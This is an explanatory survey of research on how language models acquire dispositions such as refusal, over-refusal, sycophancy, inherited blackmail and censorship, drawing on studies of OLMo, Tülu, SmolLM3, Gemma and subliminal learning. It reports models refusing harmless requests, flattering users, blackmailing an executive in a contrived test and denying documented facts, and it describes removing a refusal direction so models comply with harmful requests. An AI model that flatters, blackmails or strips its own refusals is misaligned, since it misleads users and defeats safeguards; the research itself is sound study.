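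Human preferences may otherwise teach a model little about when to refuse. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, refusals were about as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators often disagree about refusals, even when choosing the better of two refusals. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that votes from a public site where users compare chatbots did not clearly favour less harmful answers.

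A model can also learn to refuse without seeing any refusals. This can happen through reinforcement learning, where the developer doesn't have to write any answers, or through fine-tuning. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) describes a fine-tuning method that uses unsafe examples to steer a model away from harmful answers. As the models became safer, they also refused more harmless requests, as they did with Bianchi and colleagues' method. The paper concludes that refusal examples are not the cause of over-refusal, but the experiment shows only that over-refusal can happen without them.

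The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to decline both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer correctly. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost much of their general ability. Models trained in the opposite order learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general ability.

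### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

One reason is that safety training strengthens a habit many models already have. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. A formula that Bhalla and colleagues use for preference training and reinforcement learning shows why this head start matters:

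$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $\pi^*$ is the ideal probability afterwards, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If all refusals earn one reward and all other answers a lower one, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by a fixed factor. Raising the chance of refusing a request from 48% to 90% requires a factor of just under ten. Reaching 90% from a one-in-a-million chance requires a factor of about nine million. The formula doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, but the same reasoning probably applies there.

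It is less clear where pretrained models learn to refuse. Web pages collected since late 2022 may contain refusals written by ChatGPT, so the researchers also studied the first LLaMA, whose training text is older. It did not fit the pattern in which fine-tuning simply strengthens an existing mechanism. Pythia's 13% refusal rate suggests that ordinary text can teach some refusal, though the author who tested it says the model is "pretty dumb" and often writes nonsense.

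Refusal is so easy to strengthen that adding more safety data soon does more harm than good. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that as the number of safety examples grows, gains in safety shrink and refusals of harmless requests rise noticeably. A small set chosen to cover different kinds of harm and response worked better.

### What happens inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each one they found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Like the trait directions in the previous section, it is a difference between two averages, here over harmful and harmless prompts. If $r$ is that difference scaled to length 1, and $a$ is the model's activations at some point in the text, then

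$$a' = a+\alpha r \qquad\text{and}\qquad a' = a-(a\cdot r)\,r$$

respectively add the direction with strength $\alpha$ and remove it. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues took the direction from a chat model and used it to switch refusals on and off in the pretrained version, which supports the idea that fine-tuning builds on something already there.

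*Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025 that complicated this account. One found families of directions that can control refusal. The other found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so an attack can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. Some kinds concerned hate speech or crime, while others concerned incomplete questions or requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, which ranged from a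 moral objection to a brief expression of confusion.

Removing the direction for one kind of refusal, however, usually left most refusals of other kinds in place. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular subjects and styles.

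A model can also contain backup features for refusal. Prakash and colleagues searched for sets of features whose removal made a model comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the features they found made the model comply with 70% of 861 prompts, although 77 of those features were inactive beforehand. When the researchers removed only the active features, the model complied with 372 prompts, or 43%. Removing the active features had apparently switched on some of the inactive ones, which then produced the refusals.

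This evidence doesn't identify specific training examples, but it can guide a search for them. If refusals share a core mechanism, training examples about one kind of harm may well increase refusals of requests about another. An investigator who searches only the safety data on the refused subject could then miss much of the cause.

### Harmless phrases that become cues

Harmful requests usually contain much harmless language. A request for help with a fraudulent advertisement, for example, may open with "Can you help me" and mention making a video. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to refuse such requests also teaches it to associate the harmless parts with refusal. They call these parts refusal triggers.

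To test this idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove only the harm, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version. A Llama 3 model already modified to refuse very little declined 3.63% of the rewritten requests. After fine-tuning only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it declined 100%. When harmless examples were added and given 80% of the training weight, it still declined 71.37%.

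The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. That model also declined 96.39% of looser paraphrases that dropped many of the original details. The model trained on the mixture is more informative because its refusal rate fell from 71.37% on the close rewrites to 45.38% on the loosest paraphrases, as expected if the details act as cues. In a separate test with Llama 2, the model's internal representations of harmless requests were closer to the triggers for the requests it refused than for those it answered.

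Xue and colleagues then used the triggers as a remedy. They fine-tuned the modified Llama 3 on the harmful requests together with either about 22,000 general examples or 248 harmless requests that were built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
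| Refusals of general requests | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples prevented many unnecessary refusals but made the model slightly less safe, and most refusal rates stayed well above their starting levels. Oddly, a model trained on 22,000 ordinary examples refused nearly every mathematics problem. Bianchi and colleagues' models kept answering ordinary instructions after training on a similar mixture, so the choice of starting model or the weighting of the data may have made the problem worse here. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misjudge partial answers.

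When tracing an unnecessary refusal, it helps to look at the requests in the safety data as well as the responses. A refusal to explain an ordinary database command may come from hacking requests that contain words such as "inject" and "drop".

### Scoring pairs by their effect on refusal

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, score each fine-tuning pair by how it would change a simplified formula for refusal. They chose 75 sparse autoencoder features that differ in strength between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama 3.2 3B. They then fitted a linear formula that uses these features to predict how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't":

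$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the features for one test prompt, $Y$ holds the log-probabilities of "I can't", and $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights $W$. A feature with a positive weight predicts refusal, and one with a negative weight predicts compliance. The researchers call $W$ a symbolic policy.

For each training pair, the method takes one small training step on that pair alone and measures how the features and the log-probabilities change. These changes give an estimate of $\Delta W$, the change in the model's policy $W$. The pair's score is the dot product $\Delta W\cdot W$, which is positive if the pair strengthens the existing policy. Because $\Delta W$ has an entry for every feature, it can also show which kinds of request a pair affects.

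Habibi and colleagues analysed 200 pairs of requests and responses. Half were refusals from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, and half were ordinary requests with helpful answers. Some pairs had unexpected side effects. For example, one refusal to write a violent story about an animal pushed features for violence towards refusal, but it also pushed features for stereotypes about religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and a feature for copyright questions towards compliance.

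However, these are effects on the formula, which approximates the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. It beat guessing by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% accuracy against 50%.

The retraining results are also preliminary. The model fine-tuned on all 200 pairs responded appropriately to 79.5% of 200 test prompts. Removing the pairs that the method flagged and a human reviewer confirmed raised this to 84.0%, a gain of nine prompts. Removing pairs by an automatic rule instead gained one prompt. The original model had scored 85.0%. Fine-tuning lowered the score because it made the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Habibi and colleagues ran each version once and did not test removing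 pairs at random, so the nine-prompt gain could be due to chance or to the smaller training set.

### How OLMo 2 lost some of its refusals

The evidence from OLMo 2 is much stronger, because the behaviour arose in ordinary training and Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model to test their explanation. They published the study in February 2026. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* is the blog version of the same paper, so it is not independent evidence.

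After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests. After preference training, it complied with many of them if the request also included an instruction about length, tone or format. Without that instruction, both versions refused. In one case, adding a word limit raised the preference-trained version's compliance from 0% to 95%. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-weight model.

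To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri adapted the trait-direction method from the previous section. They selected 150 prompts on which the model gave harmful answers only after preference training and only with the extra instruction. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the earlier version's response from those for the later version's, then averaged the results into one direction. They computed a similar difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the direction. As a check, they added the direction to the earlier version's activations, which made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the extra instruction was present.

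In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected answer refused. Many of the requests gave detailed instructions about tone and format. Probably nobody decided to reward such compliance. The developers sampled answers from a pool of 20 models, used GPT-4o to grade them, and paired the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the others. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily score a compliant answer higher than a refusal.

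Xiao and Aranguri changed the preference data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They measured harmful responses on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 responses to each.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in the harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Switch the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
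| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% |

These are relative reductions, so a fall of 63% would take a rate of 50% down to 18.5%. Switching the labels reduced the rate more than removing the pairs did, presumably because switching trains the model to refuse the same requests. Switching also slightly lowered the model's mathematics score.

The 84% figure needs more caution because each ranking method produced a different set of four models, and the figure comes from the most effective set. Removing four models would also discard about 37% of the pairs if all 20 had contributed equally, whereas removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs discarded only 8%. Part of the fall may therefore come from training on much less preference data.

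Scoring the pairs took 12 hours on a high-end processor, compared with 128 for the gradient method, which is why it cost $30 rather than $320. But finding the 150 prompts meant generating and grading about 3.2 million responses, so the method saves money mainly when a developer can reuse the direction. Filtering and switching labels both slightly increased over-refusal, according to Goodfire's appendix, although its main text says that filtering did not worsen it.

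Training on Dolci also makes a model more willing to comply with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues found this effect of preference training in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models also refused harmless requests less often, so they had become more compliant in general. Ai2 says that Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire reports that many of the requests in these pairs used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer.

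Filtering is more promising for refusal than for most habits, and refusal was also the main exception in Rosser and Lee's tests on Olmo 3. But removing data can only stop a model from learning to comply. Bhalla and colleagues had more consistent success with reward shaping, which adds a separate score for refusal to the training objective. Increasing the weight on that score can make a model refuse more harmful requests than it did before preference training. Some of those refusals come from the developer's choice of weight, so searching the preference pairs alone would not explain them.

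## Where broad dispositions come from

Developers deliberately collect examples of refusals, but hardly any build datasets to make a model flatter its users, lean left or talk like a counsellor. A model can pick up these dispositions at any stage of training and from text on any subject, and attempts to trace them to particular examples have mostly failed. Researchers have had more success finding the stage at which a disposition appears, and they have studied flattery in the most detail.

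### Flattery from stage to stage

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. The usual explanation is that preference training causes it, because people often prefer agreeable answers, and reward models trained on their choices often score those answers higher. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on copies of three models saved before and after each training stage. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion weights), Olmo 3 Instruct (7 billion), and Tülu 3, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

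They used three tests, and a higher score on each means more sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one on a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. GPT-5.5 wrote the objections, which ranged from simple disagreement to invented citations. The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with opinions the user has just described. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Its prompts include posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong.

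| Test | Model | Before post-training | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
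| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved Olmo 3. On ELEPHANT, nearly all of the increase came before preference training. The models already accepted users' premises before post-training, and began to validate feelings and avoid direct guidance during SFT.

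The SycEval results are less consistent. All three models gave in to objections less often after SFT than before post-training, perhaps because the untuned models were worse at sticking to any answer. But SmolLM3 also has a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which gave in only 24.5% of the time, and SFT more than doubled that rate.

Yang and colleagues summarise their results by dividing each model's score after SFT by its score after preference training. This ratio is never below 92%, but it understates preference training's contribution because the scores did not start at zero. Tülu 3's score on the Perez test rose by 19.9 points over the two stages, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

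Reinforcement learning, which followed preference training in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, produced one of the largest late increases, raising Olmo 3's Perez score by 11.7 points. On the test's political questions, the model's answers matched the user's views 75.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 93.0% afterwards. A model like this may seem left-wing to one user and right-wing to another, so measuring its political lean requires controlling what information it has about the user.

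These comparisons show what each stage did to a model that had already been through the earlier ones, but not what preference training would do to a model that didn't already flatter, or which data within a stage mattered. Each developer ran each stage only once, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

### Why maths problems top the ranking

Yang and colleagues used a trait direction to look for the data responsible. They computed it by averaging the difference in activations between answers that agreed and disagreed with the user on 450 two-choice opinion questions. They then added the direction to the models' activations on 20 prompts about plausible but misguided beliefs, and a judge model rated the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for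 Olmo 3. But subtracting the direction lowered Olmo 3's rating to 16.2.

Next they scored samples from every dataset they could obtain by how far the activations pointed along the direction. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three families. SFT and preference data had the same average in SmolLM3, while preference data scored slightly higher in Olmo 3 and slightly lower in Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, so Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT probably exposed the models to more sycophancy overall.

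This count assumes that an example has the same effect in either stage, which is doubtful. In SFT the model imitates a response, while in preference training it learns from the difference between two. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so by this measure preference training does push models towards sycophancy. The count excludes reinforcement learning because the developers released the prompts and the scoring method but not the responses.

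The ranking of individual datasets is odd. For Olmo 3, the two highest-scoring datasets are grade-school maths problems and Python exercises, both written around invented characters. A third dataset is more maths. In a typical example from the top dataset, a beef farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his herd to check a claim in the news, and the response just works through the calculation. Real users' conversations with a chatbot, where one might expect flattery, scored about a quarter as high. Grade-school maths also comes first for Tülu 3. For SmolLM3, the top dataset contains summaries of messages, many of them cheerful.

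Yang and colleagues note that the high-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun", while the low-scoring ones are drier. The direction may therefore reflect a warm, obliging style more than agreement with false or foolish claims. The ranking is also unstable for Tülu 3. Computing the direction from the model before post-training instead of the final one produced a ranking that correlated only 0.18 with the original, compared with 0.91 for Olmo 3.

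Yang and colleagues say these scores don't prove causation. They changed activations in trained models but not the training data, so their work gives no reason to expect that deleting the maths problems would stop a model from flattering.

Their results don't fully rule out human preferences as a source of sycophancy either. Many of the SFT responses were written by other models that had been through preference training, so any taste for flattery among human raters could have reached Olmo 3 indirectly. As a partial check, the researchers scored pairs of human-written Reddit replies on the sycophancy direction. The reply that readers preferred scored higher in only about 52% of pairs. However, Reddit votes mostly come from onlookers, who have less reason to enjoy the flattery than the person receiving it.

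### Deleting the examples blamed for a habit

Rosser and Lee did change the training data. To make repeated retraining practical, they built a small version of Olmo 3 Think's SFT stage. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the original dataset.

They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training:

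- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour they wrote 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses. They ranked all 25,000 examples with an LLM judge, a linear probe, influence functions and a method based on shifts in activations. They then retrained the model without the top 10% and compared it with a model retrained without the same number of random examples. They repeated the test with the top 25%.

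When Rosser and Lee removed 10% of the training examples, refusal was the only behaviour for which any method clearly beat random removal. The probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks too, but that retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour, so its training had probably worked badly. Removing 25% also had little effect on most behaviours. Rosser and Lee tested the habit of presenting both sides further by removing more and more examples in order of the judge's scores. The habit faded, but no faster than with random removal.

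The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, whichever method chose them, even though only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". The judge's instructions may have contributed to this failure. Under them, the judge had to ignore the subject of each example and look for indirect signs such as deference and reluctance to disagree, which have little to do with comforting someone. But the same kind of instructions worked almost perfectly on the planted financial advice, and the other methods also failed without using them.

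Rosser and Lee also stripped the bold markers from the training examples and retrained the model, but the share of its responses with bold text did not fall.

Training the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, still produced most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. Deleting political conversations from the SFT data would therefore probably not remove the liberal lean, because the lean can appear without them.

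For refusal, Rosser and Lee tested the examples by both removing and adding them. Removing the examples that the judge and the probe ranked highest reduced refusals more than removing random ones did. Adding the top 25% to the coding problems brought refusals back, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%. Together, these results are much better evidence that the examples cause refusals than a high score is.

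### Taught in fine-tuning or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the other behaviours. One is that SFT teaches them through small effects spread over nearly all the data, so that no 10% of it matters much. The other is that the mid-trained model already has them as part of a general assistant character, and SFT only makes it adopt that character more reliably. In that case, almost any assistant-style data would be enough, including coding problems.

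They favour the second explanation for Olmo 3, whose mid-training data include reasoning traces and part of the earlier Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. To test it, they began the mid-trained model's written reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening in its own reasoning. This moved every behaviour except refusal towards its post-SFT level, and some reached it. In a second test, they cut off responses from the published Olmo 3 Think just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. The results suggested that most of the behaviours were already present after mid-training, and that SFT had taught refusal and the validation of feelings.

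Neither explanation easily accounts for validation of feelings. The model seems to have learned it from SFT, and few examples contain the usual phrase, yet filtering failed to remove the behavior. Deleting every example that contains the phrase would test more directly whether those examples cause it.

Rosser and Lee also trained the version of the model from before mid-training. After four times as much training, it acted as a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better with this version, especially for validation of feelings, and training on coding problems alone reproduced less of the full model's behaviour.

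This is roughly what one would expect if mid-training and SFT overlap in the same way as sources A and B in the earlier example. While both are present, removing part of one changes little. Without mid-training, the model's dispositions depend more on the SFT data, so it starts to matter which examples remain. The two explanations can therefore both be partly true.

One reader of the post called its title misleading, and an author agreed that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another reader tried a quick replication of the bold-text experiment with Claude's help. In the original, the share of responses with bold text rose from 29% before SFT to 96% after, but the reader measured 69% before SFT. The reader also found that removing bold markers did help when it covered the right data, not just the coding problems. The reader warned that these results could be wrong in subtle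 ways, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the original bold-text result.

A third reader suggested combining the two explanations. On this view, training strengthens a particular character, and the features of the text that do so are spread too thinly for any filter to find. One author called this reasonable, but the reader had not yet worked out how anyone could prove it wrong.

The experiment's small scale is a bigger limitation. The researchers' version gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published one. Some of the behaviours they tried to remove may therefore have reflected how often the model acted as an assistant at all, which almost any data can improve.

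Google DeepMind has had similar trouble with Gemini. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces Gemini's safety-related traits to SFT, but *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a companion post from June 2026, reports that filtering the SFT data often worked surprisingly poorly. It considers seven possible reasons and traces two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the SFT responses.

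### Adding up influence over whole sources

If single examples matter little, groups of documents may give a clearer answer. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted Olmo 3's pretraining corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 categories, such as literature in question-and-answer format. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, about 5.68 million in all, scored them with TrackStar using the Bergson library, and averaged the scores within each category.

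Averaging helps because it cancels out random error. If the errors in the scores are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ scores has an error of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the documents in one category have a true average influence of 0.05 and each score has an error of 1, a single score is almost useless. But the average of 10,000 scores has an error of 0.01, which is small enough to show that the category matters.

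Deleting a whole source also avoids part of the redundancy problem, because it removes a document's near-substitutes in the same source. But if a model can acquire a liberal lean from coding problems as well as from political conversations, the lean would remain if only one were deleted.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the documents in a category share. If an attribution method overrates short texts, for example, a category full of short texts will score too highly no matter how many the researchers sample.

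Matlin and colleagues studied capabilities, not dispositions. They used four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA for social reasoning, ARC-Challenge for scientific reasoning, and two parts of the MMLU benchmark for knowledge of social science and of science and technology. SocialIQA, which concerns people's motives and feelings, is the closest of the four to tone and moral judgment, but it measures whether a model can choose the right answer, not how the model tends to treat people.

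Across the 576 categories, influence scores for SocialIQA had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three tests, which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Question-and-answer threads, customer-support pages, and text about literature and social life tended to support social reasoning, while technical documentation did more for the other tests. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean adding literature will improve social reasoning.

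The category with the strongest average influence on SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, an unlikely main source of social understanding. A category can have a high average influence but contribute little overall if it contains few documents. The largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the researchers sampled nearly all categories equally. Their map therefore shows which kinds of text are most influential per document. A developer would have to multiply a category's average influence by its number of documents to estimate its total contribution.

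Matlin and colleagues checked the scores using unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses what it learned from chosen text. For each of the 24 topics, they had the model unlearn either the most influential documents or random documents from the same topic. They did this three times per topic, giving 72 comparisons for each test.

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy from unlearning influential documents (median) |
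|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 points |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points |

Only the SocialIQA result is convincing. The two MMLU differences are small enough to be chance, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents mattered slightly more. The comparison holds the topic constant, so it mainly tests whether the scores can identify important documents within a topic. It is weaker evidence for the map, which compares topics and formats with each other. Unlearning is also a rough substitute for retraining, because a model that has unlearned something may behave differently from one that never learned it.

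Matlin and colleagues later repeated the study on two other models with public training data, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. Unlearning again had selective effects, but the map differed between corpora. A map made for Olmo 3 is therefore a poor guide to a model whose training data are secret. Mapping another corpus would require repeating much of the original study, which took about 37,000 hours of processor time.

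### Filtering pretraining text

Changing the pretraining data directly tests an influence map, and it works well for removing knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained without text on dangerous subjects. One filter removed about 10% of the training data and did little harm to most benchmark scores. The safeguard also withstood later fine-tuning, which can easily remove refusals from a model whose weights are public.

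Dispositions respond less predictably to data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier studies in which pretraining on a smaller share of toxic text made models less toxic but harder to train to handle toxic requests well. A model may need some familiarity with abuse to recognise it and respond properly. In the paper's own experiments, which filtered out knowledge of a subject, the filtered models instead learned to refuse questions about that subject better than an unfiltered model did. A developer therefore can't assume that removing text with an unwanted trait will improve every behaviour related to that trait.

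The same caution applies to the science fiction and articles about AI risk that Grosse and colleagues linked to an assistant's odd replies. Later training stages could strengthen such behaviour, suppress it or teach it again from other data. Researchers could test this by pretraining one model with such text and one without it, giving both the same post-training and comparing the finished assistants.

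## Traits passed on by teacher models and reward signals

A model can acquire a disposition that no text in its training data displays, so an investigator who searches the data for examples of it may find nothing. The model may pick up the disposition from another model's answers on unrelated subjects, or from a reward signal that happens to favour it during reinforcement learning.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It passes on abilities efficiently, and most of Olmo 3's fine-tuning responses come from teacher models. It also passes on other properties. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) measured style, social bias, toxicity and calibration, and found that models trained on synthetic text passively inherit such properties.

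### Number lists that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case, which they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and fine-tuned a student on the lists. Students of an owl-loving teacher chose the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did. Broadly misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

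The effect rarely occurs unless teacher and student start from the same base model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher then takes a small training step $\Delta$. On any input, its outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. A student that learns to copy those outputs moves its weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The dot product of the two steps is

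$$\Delta\cdot\big(J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so for small steps the student never moves against the teacher's step, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, the two factors don't form a square and the guarantee no longer holds. Chauhan and Shah, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, describe a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits from its teacher's outputs on pure noise, provided the two shared their starting weights. The calculation doesn't predict how strongly a particular preference will transfer.

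In language models, the mechanism may be simple. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a single vector added to the activations, much like a trait direction, accounts for the transfer in the two open models they studied.

It is less clear how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results may also depend on LoRA. Measurement is also difficult. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that fine-tuning on any data can change a model's answer to a question such as "What is your favorite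 tree?", and warns that researchers may be tempted to focus on the traits that did transfer.

Even when a trait does transfer, the result can mislead an investigator about which trait the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and reports that a student can pick up a similar trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), banning suspicious tokens from the teacher's number lists weakened the transfer but did not end it.

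### Traits that pass between model families

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) used 20,000 ordinary prompts, sampled to match Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, rather than lists of numbers, which developers rarely use to train chatbots. In each experiment, a teacher model with an unwanted trait answered the prompts, and a student from a different model family trained on the answers. Using different families mostly rules out subliminal learning.

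The first trait was negative emotion, which Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express as distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Conmy trained a base version of Qwen 3.5 on Gemma's answers after removing every example in which an LLM judge detected even slight negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 on the test's 0-to-10 scale of negative emotion, clearly above a student taught by a Llama model. Stricter filtering, which removed about twice as many examples, lowered the score only to 0.63. Most of the student's negative remarks were mild, though one read "My mind is going around the drain".

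The student may have been negative because it had learned to identify itself as Gemma and was drawing on pretraining text about Gemma. Conmy removed every response containing words such as "Google" or "Gemma" and retrained. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as negative.

The other two traits were blackmail and political censorship. The blackmail test is a contrived office scenario in which a model can protect its assigned goal by threatening to reveal an executive's affair. The censorship test measures how often a model denies documented facts about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tiananmen.

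| | Blackmail | Denial of documented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 100% (Gemma 4 31B) | about 44% (Qwen 3.5 9B) |
| Student before distillation | 4.7% (Nemotron 3 Super) | about 1% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Student after distillation | 26% | over 30% |
| After deleting related examples | 26% | about 35% |
| With another teacher's answers on related prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

For blackmail, the related examples were 844 role-play prompts. For censorship, a classifier found only four China-related examples among the 20,000, which left almost nothing to delete, so Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the data. The student's denials fell to about 5% when Gemma answered the new prompts honestly, and rose to 48% when Qwen answered them.

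Students don't always inherit a teacher's traits. The same blackmailing teacher had no effect on the Qwen student, which blackmailed in at most 1% of trials. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found no inherited censorship. They work at CTGT, a company that offers its own distilled finance model. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls, but students trained on its financial reasoning were no more censored than the original American model. This finding may be compatible with Conmy's, because Conmy used much more varied prompts and mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content may carry the censorship.

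### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

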